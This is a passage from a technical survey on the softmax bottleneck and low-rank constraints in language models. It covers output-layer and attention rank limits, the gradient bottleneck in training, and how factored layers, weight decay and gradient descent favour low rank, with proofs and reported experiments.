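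Yang and colleagues also proved which distributions a model can match exactly, assuming the network below the output layer can compute any vector for any context. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities fixes the difference between their scores, so subtracting a fixed reference token's score from every score in the same row turns any valid score matrix into the same matrix of log-odds, log(pⱼ / p_ref). This matrix is itself a valid score matrix, and no other has a lower rank, because the subtraction cannot raise the rank. A model of hidden size d can therefore match the target distributions exactly if and only if the log-odds matrix has rank d or less. The reference column of that matrix is zero, so its rank is at most V − 1 and a hidden size of V − 1 is always enough.

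A model with hidden size d = 1 cannot match some pairs of distributions over three tokens. Suppose the true probabilities are (½, ¼, ¼) in one context and (¼, ½, ¼) in another. With the third token as reference, the log-odds are (log 2, 0) and (0, log 2), which form a matrix of rank 2. The model has one number wᵢ per token and one number x per context, and the logit of token i is xwᵢ. The first context requires x(w₂ − w₃) = 0 with x not zero, so w₂ = w₃. The second context requires tokens 2 and 3 to have different probabilities, which is impossible if w₂ = w₃, so the model can match either context alone but not both.

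In a larger model, the limit imposes fixed relations between probabilities. If the output vectors of four tokens satisfy w_a + w_b = w_c + w_d, then p_a p_b = p_c p_d in every context. The model therefore cannot give a and b 45% each and c and d 5% each. A vocabulary of V tokens has at least V − 1 − d independent relations of this kind, though most of them involve many tokens. The dense output layer of the 270M Gemma model already imposes at least 261,503 relations on 262,143 log-odds, and factoring it at rank 128 would add 512 more.

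These relations do harm only if real text breaks them. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it does, because the likely next word depends on context in subtle ways. They could not prove it, since nobody knows the true probabilities of natural language, so they tested the idea indirectly with an output layer that has no rank limit. Their mixture of softmaxes computes several next-token distributions from one context and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of a sum is not linear, so the average can have log-probabilities of any rank. As a control, they averaged the vectors before applying a single softmax, which keeps the limit. These were the results on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

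| Output layer | Vector length | Rank of log-probabilities | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 400 | 58.95 |
| Averaged vectors, one softmax | 280 | 280 | 57.55 |
| Average of 15 softmaxes | 280 | 9,981 | 55.97 |

The last two models have the same number of parameters, so the 1.6-point gap between them is better evidence about rank than the three-point gap between the first and the last. In a sweep from three to 15 softmaxes, the rank rose from 6,467 to 9,981 and perplexity fell from 58.62 to 55.97, but the number of softmaxes changed along with the rank. A character-level test better separates the effect of rank from the effect of mixing. The character vocabulary is smaller than the hidden size, so a single softmax has no rank limit, and mixing did not help. The mixture also made training two to three times slower in most settings. All of these models were recurrent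 networks far smaller than current ones.

### Attention patterns and head size

An attention head applies the same softmax to scores whose rank is at most the head size h. For n tokens whose vectors are the rows of an n × d matrix X, the scores are

S = (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ / √h,

an n × n matrix. The head applies softmax to each row, so row i of the resulting attention pattern P lists how much token i attends to each token. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, asked which patterns a head can produce if training can set W_Q and W_K freely. They proved that a single head whose size equals the hidden size d can produce every pattern with positive entries if d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent. If d is smaller than n, there are token vectors and patterns for which no choice of weights works.

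Their proof of the positive half builds the weights directly, in three steps:

1. Because the rows of X are independent, the matrix X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ satisfies XX⁺ = I. Set W_Q = X⁺Q and W_K = X⁺K, where Q and K are n × h matrices still to be chosen. The token vectors then cancel, and S = QKᵀ / √h.
2. Let the first n columns of Q be √h log P and the first n columns of K be the identity matrix, and fill the remaining columns with zeros. This needs h ≥ n. The scores are now S = log P.
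3. Softmax returns exp(log Pᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of row i of P. Each row sums to one, so the result is exactly P.

The entries of P must be positive because zero has no logarithm. The construction uses only h ≥ n and independent token vectors, so it also works for a head smaller than the hidden size.

For the negative half, Bhojanapalli and colleagues take d = 1 and n = 2, with token vectors 1 and 0. The weights are two single numbers, and the scores are

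S = [ W_Q W_K  0 ; 0  0 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The second row is zero whatever the weights are, so the second token always splits its attention evenly. It can never attend 75% to the first token and 25% to itself.

This counterexample depends on the zero vector, which always gives a zero query, so a head of any size would fail in the same way. It shows the effect of dependent token vectors, which are unavoidable when the hidden size is below n. If the token vectors are independent, the scores can be any matrix of rank h or less and, as with the output layer, the head can produce P if and only if the log-odds of P have rank at most h. For n tokens that rank never exceeds n − 1, so a head of size n − 1 is enough. Two independent tokens need only a head of size one. Three tokens that each give half of their attention to themselves and a quarter to each of the others need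 a head of size two.

Language models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The scores for later tokens don't matter, so a low-rank score matrix has fewer entries to match. But every token in the second half of an n-token text can attend to the whole first half, and the log-odds in that block can have rank n/2, so a causal head smaller than n/2 still cannot produce some attention patterns.

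When Bhojanapalli and colleagues wrote, models could still meet the threshold. BERT-large, a 2018 language model from Google with a hidden size of 1,024, was pretrained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, so its heads fell below the threshold only if there were more than eight of them. In their comparisons, scores did slip beyond eight heads. Current models are far below the threshold, since the released models in the previous section have head sizes of 128 to 512 and such models process texts of many thousands of tokens. They work well anyway, so either they seldom need the patterns that the theorem rules out or they approximate them closely enough.

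### Eight tokens on a circle

Softmax can turn scores of very low rank into attention patterns that are sharp and have full rank. Place eight tokens evenly around a circle, so that token k has the vector (cos θₖ, sin θₖ) with θₖ = 45° × k. Let the score between tokens i and j be

sᵢⱼ = β cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = β (cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ),

where β is a scale. The right-hand side is a sum of two products, so the 8 × 8 score matrix has rank 2 for any β. At β = 20, a token's score with itself is 20, its score with each neighbour is 14.1, and the other scores are zero or negative. Softmax gives the matching token

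1 / (1 + 2e^(−5.86) + …) ≈ 0.994

and each neighbour about 0.003. The attention pattern is almost the identity matrix and has rank 8.

The logarithms of these weights still have rank 3, consistent with the bound of h + 1. The limit applies to the scores and the log-probabilities, but exponentiating removes it. A count of directions, such as 2 out of 8, is therefore a poor guide to how precisely a head can attend.

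The price is the size of the scores. With n tokens on the circle, the gap between a token's score with itself and its score with a neighbour is β(1 − cos(2π/n)), which is about 2π²β/n² for large n. Keeping the gap at 5.86 requires a scale that grows about as n²:

| Tokens on the circle | Scale needed for 0.994 on the matching token |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20 |
| 16 | 77 |
| 128 | 4,860 |
| 2,048 | 1.24 million |

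Such scores are hard to train and store. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, adjacent numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8% of their size. Above roughly 70 tokens, the gap between the two largest scores is smaller than that, so both can round to the same number.

Extra dimensions greatly reduce the scores needed to pick out a single token. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a token's score with any other token stays far below its score with itself. For 2,048 tokens with random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, a scale of 15 would typically give the matching token more than 0.99 of the attention weight. A head of size 128 can therefore pick out single tokens in such a text with modest scores, even though its size is far below the threshold of n.

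Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved a general result of this kind for sparse patterns, in which each token attends to at most k others and at most k others attend to it. For fixed tolerances, the head size they need grows only as the logarithm of n, including for causal attention. They fix W_Q and W_K and vary only the token vectors, which is closer to a trained model than Bhojanapalli's setting, where the weights are tailored to one sequence. The proof starts from a matrix B that holds the shifted logarithms of the target attention weights and is zero elsewhere. It splits B into two factors with the SVD and projects both onto a random subspace of dimension h/2, which roughly preserves all the inner products by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. One half of each token's vector then serves as its query and the other half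 as its key.

The constants in the bound are large. With k = 1, a tolerance of 1% on the unwanted weights and nearly the loosest allowed tolerance on the rest, the formula gives a head size of about 13,700 at 2,048 tokens. The head size drops below n only above about 17,500 tokens. The 1% tolerance is also weak for long texts, since 2,047 unwanted tokens at 1% each would together have about twenty times the weight of the wanted one. If the tolerance shrinks as 1/n, the required head size grows as the cube of log n. That is still much slower than n, but the theorem explains the trend better than it predicts the head size that a real model needs.

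Patterns that spread attention over several tokens show more clearly what a low rank rules out. On the circle, a token can split its attention evenly between two neighbouring tokens by pointing its query halfway between them, but it cannot do this for two tokens on opposite sides. Opposite tokens have scores a and −a, so the product of their weights is 1/Z², where Z is the softmax denominator. The eight tokens form four opposite pairs, and each pair adds at least 2 to Z because eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ is never below 2. Z is therefore at least 8, and the smaller weight is at most 1/8, however large the scale. The same argument holds at the output layer when a model has to choose between two unrelated next words, and adding dimensions solves the problem in both places.

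### A low-rank embedding under a wide network

Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, studied the input embedding. If it has rank r, all token vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace of the hidden space before the model adds position information. They proved, for a simplified transformer, that the layers above can then make little use of a hidden size larger than r.

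Their measure of what a network can express is the separation rank, which counts how strongly a function ties two halves of its input together. Split the input positions into equal sets A and B. The separation rank of a function is the smallest number of terms in a sum

g₁(A) g′₁(B) + g₂(A) g′₂(B) + …

that equals it. A function with separation rank one treats the two halves independently. For a vocabulary of finite size, the separation rank is the ordinary rank of a table with one row for each possible content of A and one column for each possible content of B.

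For a network with L layers, hidden size d and embedding rank r, Wies and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the separation rank is at most of order

L × min(r, d),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The proof counts polynomial terms. They drop the softmax and the feed-forward layers, so each attention layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, all of which are linear in its input. The output of a layer is a polynomial of degree three, and after L layers the degree is 3ᴸ. Every single term of a polynomial is a product of powers of the inputs, which splits into a part from A and a part from B, so it has separation rank one. The number of terms bounds the separation rank of the whole. If the embedding has rank r, r variables per token are enough to write the polynomial, and a finer count removes the dependence on the length of the text. This leaves a bound of order (3ᴸ + r)ʳ, whose logarithm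 is close to rL log 3 when 3ᴸ is much larger than r. The hidden size d has dropped out.

They also proved a lower bound of order L × (min(r, d) − H) for a network with H heads per layer, which nearly matches the upper bound. It holds for almost all weights if L is greater than log₃ d and H is less than r. For the ordinary vocabulary embedding, the proof also requires texts of unlimited length. So if r is below d, adding layers increases what the network can express, while widening it barely does. One version of ALBERT, a 2019 Google language model that factors its embedding to save parameters, has r = 128 and d = 4,096. The theorem caps the logarithm of its separation rank at 1/32 of what a full-rank embedding would allow at the same depth.

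The same reasoning applies where a narrow vector lies between wide layers. Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model has a hidden size of about 1,000, but its 128 attention heads of size 128 have a combined width of about 16,000. The bound depends on the smaller figure, so Wies and colleagues predicted that much of the attention layers' size was wasted. In a later version of the model, the hidden size and the combined attention width are both about 4,000.

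The proof omits feed-forward layers, which could undo the limit. A low-rank embedding loses no information about which token is present, since even one number per token can tell them all apart. A feed-forward layer can bend an r-dimensional set of token vectors so that they span the whole hidden space, after which the layers above are no longer confined to r directions. Wies and colleagues defend the omission by citing a transformer that runs all its attention layers before any feed-forward layer and still performs comparably to the ordinary design. Their training runs with ordinary transformers also agreed with the theory. The theorem gives a reason to expect a low embedding rank to hurt a real model, but only experiments can show by how much.

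### Fitting real next-token distributions

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden size of two already lets a model give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size V. In the proof, the output vectors of all tokens lie at distinct points on a circle, and the final vector for a context is α times the output vector of its most likely token. At α = 0 every token has probability 1/V, and as α grows the probability of the chosen token rises continuously towards one. The true probability of the most likely token is at least 1/V, so some α gives the right value. Greedy generation, which always picks the most likely token, therefore loses nothing in principle. However, the scores can become very large. With the 49,152-token vocabulary used in the paper's experiments, giving one token a probability of 0.994 would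 take an α of about 720 million.

Most models sample from several likely tokens, so getting only the top token right is not enough. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derived bounds for the m most likely tokens and found that even a random output matrix can get their probabilities right for fairly large m. If the output vectors of m tokens are linearly independent, a final vector of length d ≥ m can give those tokens any m scores by solving m linear equations. The difficulty is keeping the scores of the other V − m tokens low, because the same final vector determines them. Basri and Jacobs supported the bounds with tests on random and trained matrices, and they question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models. They also derived an upper limit on how many probabilities any output matrix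 can specify, so some restriction remains.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how closely predictions of limited rank can fit real text. He used Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, and counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings in that data. A model with no limits would minimise its training loss by predicting the resulting frequencies. He then fitted two matrices to these frequencies, with no constraint except the rank limit. One matrix held a vector of length 2,560 for each string, and the other held a vector of the same length for each token. That length is the hidden size of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

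The fitted distributions were far closer to the real frequencies than those of any Pythia model, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Izzo measured closeness by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On this sample, the rank limit therefore accounts for only a small part of the trained models' error. He concludes that the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues does not hold. The two findings are compatible if natural language has a high exact rank but most of its directions matter little, because Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns exact equality and Izzo's test measures distance.

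Izzo points out a gap in his test. He fitted one set of output vectors to 84,000 strings, whereas a Pythia model uses one set for about 300 billion predictions in training. He notes that his strings occur about 254 billion times in the training data, which narrows the difference, but whether the low-rank fit would hold on much larger samples is an open question. The fit also chooses the best vector for each string directly, while a trained model has to compute it from the text. The fit therefore shows that good low-rank predictions exist, but gives little evidence about whether training can find them.

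Researchers still disagree on how much the limit matters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial obstacle in practice and cites Basri and Jacobs among its evidence, although their result mostly counts against that view.

### The output layer as a bottleneck in training

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does most of its harm during training. For one context, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a one at the token that came next and zeros elsewhere. Backpropagation multiplies this vector of V entries by Wᵀ and passes only d numbers to the layers below, so any part of p − y that Wᵀ maps to zero never reaches them.

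The proof compares the change that training makes to the scores with the change that would lower the loss fastest if each score could be changed independently. The scores are FWᵀ. To first order, a small step changes them by (ΔF)Wᵀ + F(ΔW)ᵀ, a sum of two matrices each of rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d. The ideal change is in the direction opposite to the gradient, a matrix whose row for each context is proportional to p minus the observed frequencies of the next token.

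They show that this gradient matrix has nearly full rank. Their proof uses K contexts that the training data always continue with the same token, a different token for each context. In the K × K block of the matrix for these contexts and tokens, each diagonal entry is pᵢᵢ − 1 and the other entries are positive probabilities. The probabilities in a full row sum to one, so 1 − pᵢᵢ equals the sum of all the other probabilities in the row. If K is smaller than V, the block leaves out some of these probabilities, so each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the other entries in its row of the block. This makes the block invertible, so the gradient matrix has rank at least K. In natural text K can come close to V. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the actual change differs from the ideal one by at least the singular values of the gradient matrix beyond the first 2d.

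The theorem shows that there is a gap but not that it is large, so Godey and Artzi measured it on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, using 10,000 web documents. The part of the gradient that the output layer discards has 95% to 99% of the full gradient's norm. The discarded and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the full gradient, and the surviving part still has between 14% and 31% of the full norm. This ratio equals the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the full gradient, which Godey and Artzi report separately as mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

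The trained output layers seem to preserve the gradient hardly better than a random subspace would. On average, a random d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space keeps about √(d/V) of a vector's norm. This is 12% for the smallest GPT-2, which has a hidden size of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, and 29% for a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. A better choice of directions is possible in principle, because for Pythia-1B fewer than 1,000 singular directions hold 70% of the gradient.

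To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of educational web text. The models had the same six-layer transformer with a hidden size of 4,096 and differed only in the inner width D of their factorised output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096.

| Inner width D | Average benchmark score after 5B tokens | After 11B tokens |
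|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| 128 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| 256 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| 512 | 47.8 | 49.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| 2,048 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| 4,096 | 48.9 | 50.8 |

The validation loss improved with every increase in D. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, a sixteenfold speedup. Benchmark scores rose by seven points between D = 32 and D = 256, but by less than two between 256 and 4,096. At D = 256, the two factors of the output layer have 13.6 million parameters, compared with 201 million for the dense matrix.

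This sweep can't separate the gradient bottleneck from the older bottleneck, the limited rank of the scores. Lowering D reduces both that rank and the number of directions through which the gradient returns, so a higher loss could come from either.

Godey and Artzi designed a second experiment in which limited expressivity could not explain a failure. In their invented language, SpamLang, every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so a model only has to copy the previous token. Their circle construction proves that a transformer with a hidden size of two could do this. They trained a transformer with a hidden size of 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. Some of these models repeated a symbol for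 a few steps and then drifted to others.

They note that each symbol occurs about 300 times on average even in the largest vocabulary. But each sequence repeats a single symbol 64 times, so those occurrences fall in only about five sequences, compared with about 625 sequences per symbol when the vocabulary has 1,024 symbols. The model has to learn a vector for every symbol, so part of the failure may come from having too few separate examples of each. A test that kept the number of sequences per symbol fixed would show how much of the failure remains for the gradient bottleneck to explain.

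Output layers that raise the rank of the scores do not remove this limit. Any function that maps d numbers to V scores has a matrix of derivatives with rank at most d, and the gradient has to pass back through that matrix. This applies to the mixture of softmaxes and to newer designs such as *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026). That model gives each token a short code, for example three numbers each below 10,240, and predicts the numbers one at a time, updating its vector between predictions. A token's log-probability is the sum of three scores computed from three different vectors, so the rank can reach 3d + 1 instead of d + 1. At an equal size of one billion parameters, the model scored 35.8% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 30.4% for a standard model, but it did slightly worse on a set of science questions. Because tokens also share vectors in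 this design, the gains may not come from the higher rank.

Godey and Artzi tried to correct the gradient directly. They pushed the columns of the output matrix towards being perpendicular, added a penalty for misalignment between the actual and the ideal change in the scores, and sent the gradient back through a different matrix. All three changes slowed convergence. They take this as a sign that the output layer needs a new design. It could also mean that following the full gradient more closely is the wrong goal.

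In a further test on trained models, changing the scores directly along the full gradient lowered the loss on a batch of 1,024 tokens far more than an equally large change made through the final vectors. But the direct change adjusts each context's scores separately and carries nothing over to other contexts, so a model that learned this way would memorise its training text. The rank limit forces contexts to share output directions, which slows the fit to each batch but may also help a model generalise.

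## Mathematical reasons why a thin bottleneck regularises

A thin bottleneck can reduce overfitting in three ways. The inner width caps the rank, which leaves the layer fewer degrees of freedom for fitting noise. Weight decay on the two factors penalises the singular values of their product, even if the inner width is too large to limit the rank. Gradient descent on a product of matrices learns strong directions before weak ones, even without a rank cap or weight decay. A factored model usually combines these effects, but their proofs rest on different assumptions, some of which fail in ordinary language-model training.

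### The hard cap and generalisation bounds

A model overfits if its loss on new data is much higher than its loss on the training data. A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on this gap. The simplest one counts possible models. If a model has P parameters of 16 bits each, it is one of at most 2^(16P) models. For any single model fixed in advance, and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that the average over N independent examples understates the true loss by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). Adding this probability over all possible models gives, with 95% confidence,

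gap ≤ √((11.1P + 3) / 2N).

Factoring a matrix lowers P and so lowers the bound, but the bound is very loose. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) used 20 training tokens per parameter for most of its models. At that ratio, even if every token were an independent example, the bound would allow the error rate to be 53 percentage points higher on new text than on the training text. Halving the parameters lowers this to 37 points. The bound is close to vacuous, the term for a bound that allows every possible outcome.

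Sharper bounds use the rank directly. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives bounds for a fully connected network with L layers of width w. With dense matrices, the number of examples needed to guarantee a small generalisation gap grows as w²L², ignoring logarithmic factors. If every matrix has rank r, it grows as wrL². At width 4,096 and rank 512, this scaling requires an eighth as many examples.

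Trained matrices seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so Ledent and colleagues extend the bound to matrices that are only close to low rank. They split each matrix's singular value decomposition at a threshold. The part above the threshold has few directions, so they bound its capacity by counting its parameters. The part below has many directions but a small norm, so they bound its capacity using the norm. The best threshold balances these two contributions to the overall bound.

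Purely norm-based bounds do much worse. One older bound multiplies the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers. A matrix with spectral norm 1 and r equal singular values has squared Frobenius norm r, so the product over L such layers is rᴸ. For 12 layers of rank 10, the bound would require about 10¹² examples. Ledent and colleagues describe norm-based bounds as largely vacuous.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) derives a rank-based bound on the excess risk of multi-layer transformers, which is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The part of the bound that comes from limited data shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, instead of the usual 1/√N. Li and colleagues describe this part as controlled by the sum of the ranks across layers, but each rank in the sum comes with an unspecified constant. That constant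 has to grow with the length of the output, because a rank-one matrix can still send a given input to any vector in its output space. The sum of ranks therefore understates how much wide, low-rank matrices add to the bound. The theorem also assumes independent examples, bounded inputs, a single number as the output and training that finds the lowest possible loss. Of these assumptions, language model pretraining meets only the one about bounded inputs, because normalisation layers keep the inputs to each block bounded.

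A 2026 result comes with numbers. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, train networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They factor each weight matrix as ABᵀ and give every entry of A and B its own mean and spread. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to such models. It limits the gap by roughly √(KL / 2N), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the distribution from one fixed in advance. Because the entries are independent, KL is a sum with one term per entry. A dense matrix has mn terms and a factored one r(m + n), so if the terms are of similar size, factoring multiplies the complexity term of the bound by

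√(r(m + n) / mn).

For a 64 × 256 matrix at rank 11, this factor is 0.46.

Toure and Stephens computed the PAC-Bayes bound for a trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1, which was the case up to a rank of about 11. At full rank it was uninformative in every configuration. A different bound, based on how well the network could fit random noise, fell from 45.56 at full rank to 18.97 at low rank, still far above 1. The LSTM they used to forecast air pollution in Beijing has ranks of 14 and 20, above the range in which the PAC-Bayes bound is informative.

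The measured errors only partly support the bounds, which favour the low-rank model. On the Beijing data, the average error was 10.63 for the factored network and 10.55 for the dense Bayesian one, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. In classifying film reviews, a factored transformer was right 80.6% of the time, a dense Bayesian one 75.2% and an ordinary dense one 81.2%. The factored model's advantage over the dense Bayesian one may therefore come mostly from how poorly the dense Bayesian method trains.

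Rank-based bounds also cover only one side of the choice. A lower rank narrows the gap between training and test loss, but it can raise both. Toure and Stephens bound this cost for a single layer. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of change in the layer's output, and inputs have length at most R, truncating a dense matrix to rank r raises the expected loss by at most

K R √(σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …).

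These singular values depend on the data, so the architecture alone does not determine them. Toure and Stephens chose ranks using short trial runs rather than their own bounds.

### Decaying the factors penalises the nuclear norm

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where λ is the strength of the decay and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. ‖W‖² also equals the sum of the squared singular values of W.

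In a factored layer, the decay acts on A and B separately, so the penalty is (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). Many pairs of factors have the same product W, and training can lower the penalty without changing the layer's output by moving to a cheaper pair. For the cheapest pair,

min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + … ,

where the minimum is over all pairs with ABᵀ = W. The right-hand side is the nuclear norm of W. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, cite a 2005 paper by Nathan Srebro and Adi Shraibman for this identity.

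The proof has two steps:

1. No pair is cheaper than the nuclear norm. Write the singular value decomposition as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. Their sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀWV = (UᵀA)(VᵀB)ᵀ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this trace is at most ‖UᵀA‖ ‖VᵀB‖. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, so the product is at most ‖A‖ ‖B‖. Finally, ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative.
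2. One pair reaches the nuclear norm. Take A = U√Σ and B = V√Σ. Their product is UΣVᵀ = W, and ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² both equal σ₁ + σ₂ + …, so half their sum is the nuclear norm.

The second step needs an inner width of at least the rank of W, which any W that the layer can represent satisfies.

Penalising the sum of the singular values can reduce them to exactly zero, because the derivative of λσ is λ however small σ is. Penalising the sum of their squares makes them smaller but never zero, because the derivative of (λ/2)σ² is λσ, which shrinks along with σ.

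Suppose a layer has to fit the matrix M = diag(3, 1) with loss ½‖W − M‖² and weight decay λ = 1. The best W keeps the singular directions of M, so each singular value σ can be optimised separately against its target s. Decaying a dense W means minimising ½(σ − s)² + ½σ², which gives σ = s/2 and W = diag(1.5, 0.5). Decaying the factors instead means minimising ½(σ − s)² + σ, which gives σ = s − 1, or zero if s is 1 or less, so W = diag(2, 0).

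| Layer | Weight decay | Fitted matrix | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | none | diag(3, 1) | 2 |
| Dense | λ = 1 | diag(1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Factored, inner width 2 | none | diag(3, 1) | 2 |
| Factored, inner width 2 | λ = 1 | diag(2, 0) | 1 |
| Factored, inner width 1 | none | diag(3, 0) | 1 |
| Factored, inner width 1 | λ = 1 | diag(2, 0) | 1 |

An inner width of 2 does not limit the rank of a 2 × 2 matrix, so the loss of rank in the fourth row comes entirely from the decay. The hard rank cap in the fifth row removes the weak direction and leaves the strong one at full size, whereas the decay also shrinks the strong direction. Penalising the product ABᵀ instead of the factors (Frobenius decay) would restore the dense result, diag(1.5, 0.5), at inner width 2.

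Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same rule for a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They also prove a version for any differentiable loss. A pair A, B is a local minimum of the loss with weight decay on both factors exactly when the factors are balanced, meaning AᵀA = BᵀB, and their product is a local minimum, within the rank limit, of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty.

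Training balances the factors long before it finishes. Let −G be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W. With very small steps, the factors change at the rates GB − λA and GᵀA − λB. When these rates are used to compute the change in AᵀA and in BᵀB, the terms that contain G are the same in both and cancel in the difference, which leaves

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB).

The imbalance therefore shrinks exponentially, whatever the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models for roughly 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001. At that rate and with a decay of 0.1, the imbalance would, by the formula, shrink by a factor of e about every 5,000 steps.

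Weight decay favours low rank more strongly when a matrix is a product of more than two factors. Ledent and colleagues state that the smallest average squared norm of L factors whose product is a given matrix is the sum of σ^(2/L) over that matrix's singular values. For singular values 3 and 1, this is 4 with two factors, 3.08 with three and 2.25 with ten, and it approaches the rank, 2, as L grows. In latent attention, the score matrix of one head is a product of four learned matrices, two for the queries and two for the keys. The identity suggests a stronger push towards low rank there, but it doesn't apply exactly, because the heads share the compressing matrices.

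### AdamW breaks the exact equivalence

Kobayashi and colleagues' exact results assume that training follows the gradient itself. Most large language models are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size and applies weight decay separately, without this division. When plain gradient descent converges, λA = GB and λB = GᵀA, which together imply AᵀA = BᵀB. Under AdamW, λA instead equals GB with each entry scaled separately, so the argument fails.

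In the diag(3, 1) example, AdamW's weight decay removes neither direction at λ = 1 or λ = 0.1 if both factors start as the same small diagonal matrix. With exact gradients, AdamW's division makes every rescaled gradient about 1 in size, whether the true gradient is large or small. At λ = 1, decay balances an update of that size when a parameter reaches 1, so no entry of the factors can settle above 1, and the product ends close to diag(1, 1), which has rank 2. At λ = 0.1, a common setting for language models, the limit on each entry is 10, well above what the fit needs, and the product ends almost exactly at diag(3, 1).

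An appendix to Kobayashi and colleagues' paper argues that AdamW can still reach the same solutions as an ordinary penalty, but only when gradients are much smaller than ε, a small constant in the denominator of AdamW's update. The equivalent penalty then has strength ελ, where λ is the weight decay. Their language models use ε = 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 would correspond to a penalty of 10⁻⁹, which is too weak to matter.

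Gradient noise better explains any effect in practice. Each batch of text gives a different gradient, and this variation keeps the denominators far above ε. If a parameter's gradient fluctuates by η, the parameter settles roughly where a penalty of strength λη would put it. Decay then penalises the factors, more strongly for parameters with noisier gradients. It matches the nuclear norm only if the noise is about equal across all entries of A and B.

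### What gradient descent prefers without decay

Factors can favour low rank even with no cap and no decay. Suppose that training on M = diag(3, 1) uses exact gradients and very small steps, and that A and B start as the same tiny diagonal matrix. Each singular value σ of the product then follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ),

where s is its target. Growth is proportional to the current value, so a singular value that starts near zero grows exponentially, at a rate of 2s. If both start at 10⁻⁶, the one with target 3 gets halfway at time 2.5 and the one with target 1 at time 6.9. At time 4, the product is about diag(3, 0.003), in effect a matrix of rank one. A dense W instead follows dσ/dt = s − σ, and both of its singular values get halfway at the same time, 0.7.

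If training continues, the factored layer still ends at diag(3, 1). The bias therefore affects the result only if training stops early or if the data don't determine the whole matrix. Researchers have mostly studied the second case in matrix completion, where the task is to recover a matrix from some of its entries. Many matrices fit the known entries exactly, and the question is which one gradient descent finds.

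In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues found in experiments that gradient descent on full-size factors tended to reach solutions with a low nuclear norm, even though the loss did not penalise the nuclear norm. They conjectured that, as the step size and the starting values approach zero, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Gradient descent would then favour a low nuclear norm, as weight decay on the factors does, but without worsening the fit.

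Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found a stronger preference in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). Their factorisations consistently recovered matrices better than explicit minimisation of the nuclear norm did. They suspected that no simple norm describes the bias and that an explanation would have to follow the training dynamics. Adding factors sharpens the preference because the growth equation for L equal factors is dσ/dt = Lσ^(2−2/L)(s − σ), so small singular values grow more slowly as L increases. If both products again start at 10⁻⁶, then when the direction with target 3 is half learned, the other direction has reached about 0.00014 with two factors but only 0.000003 with three.

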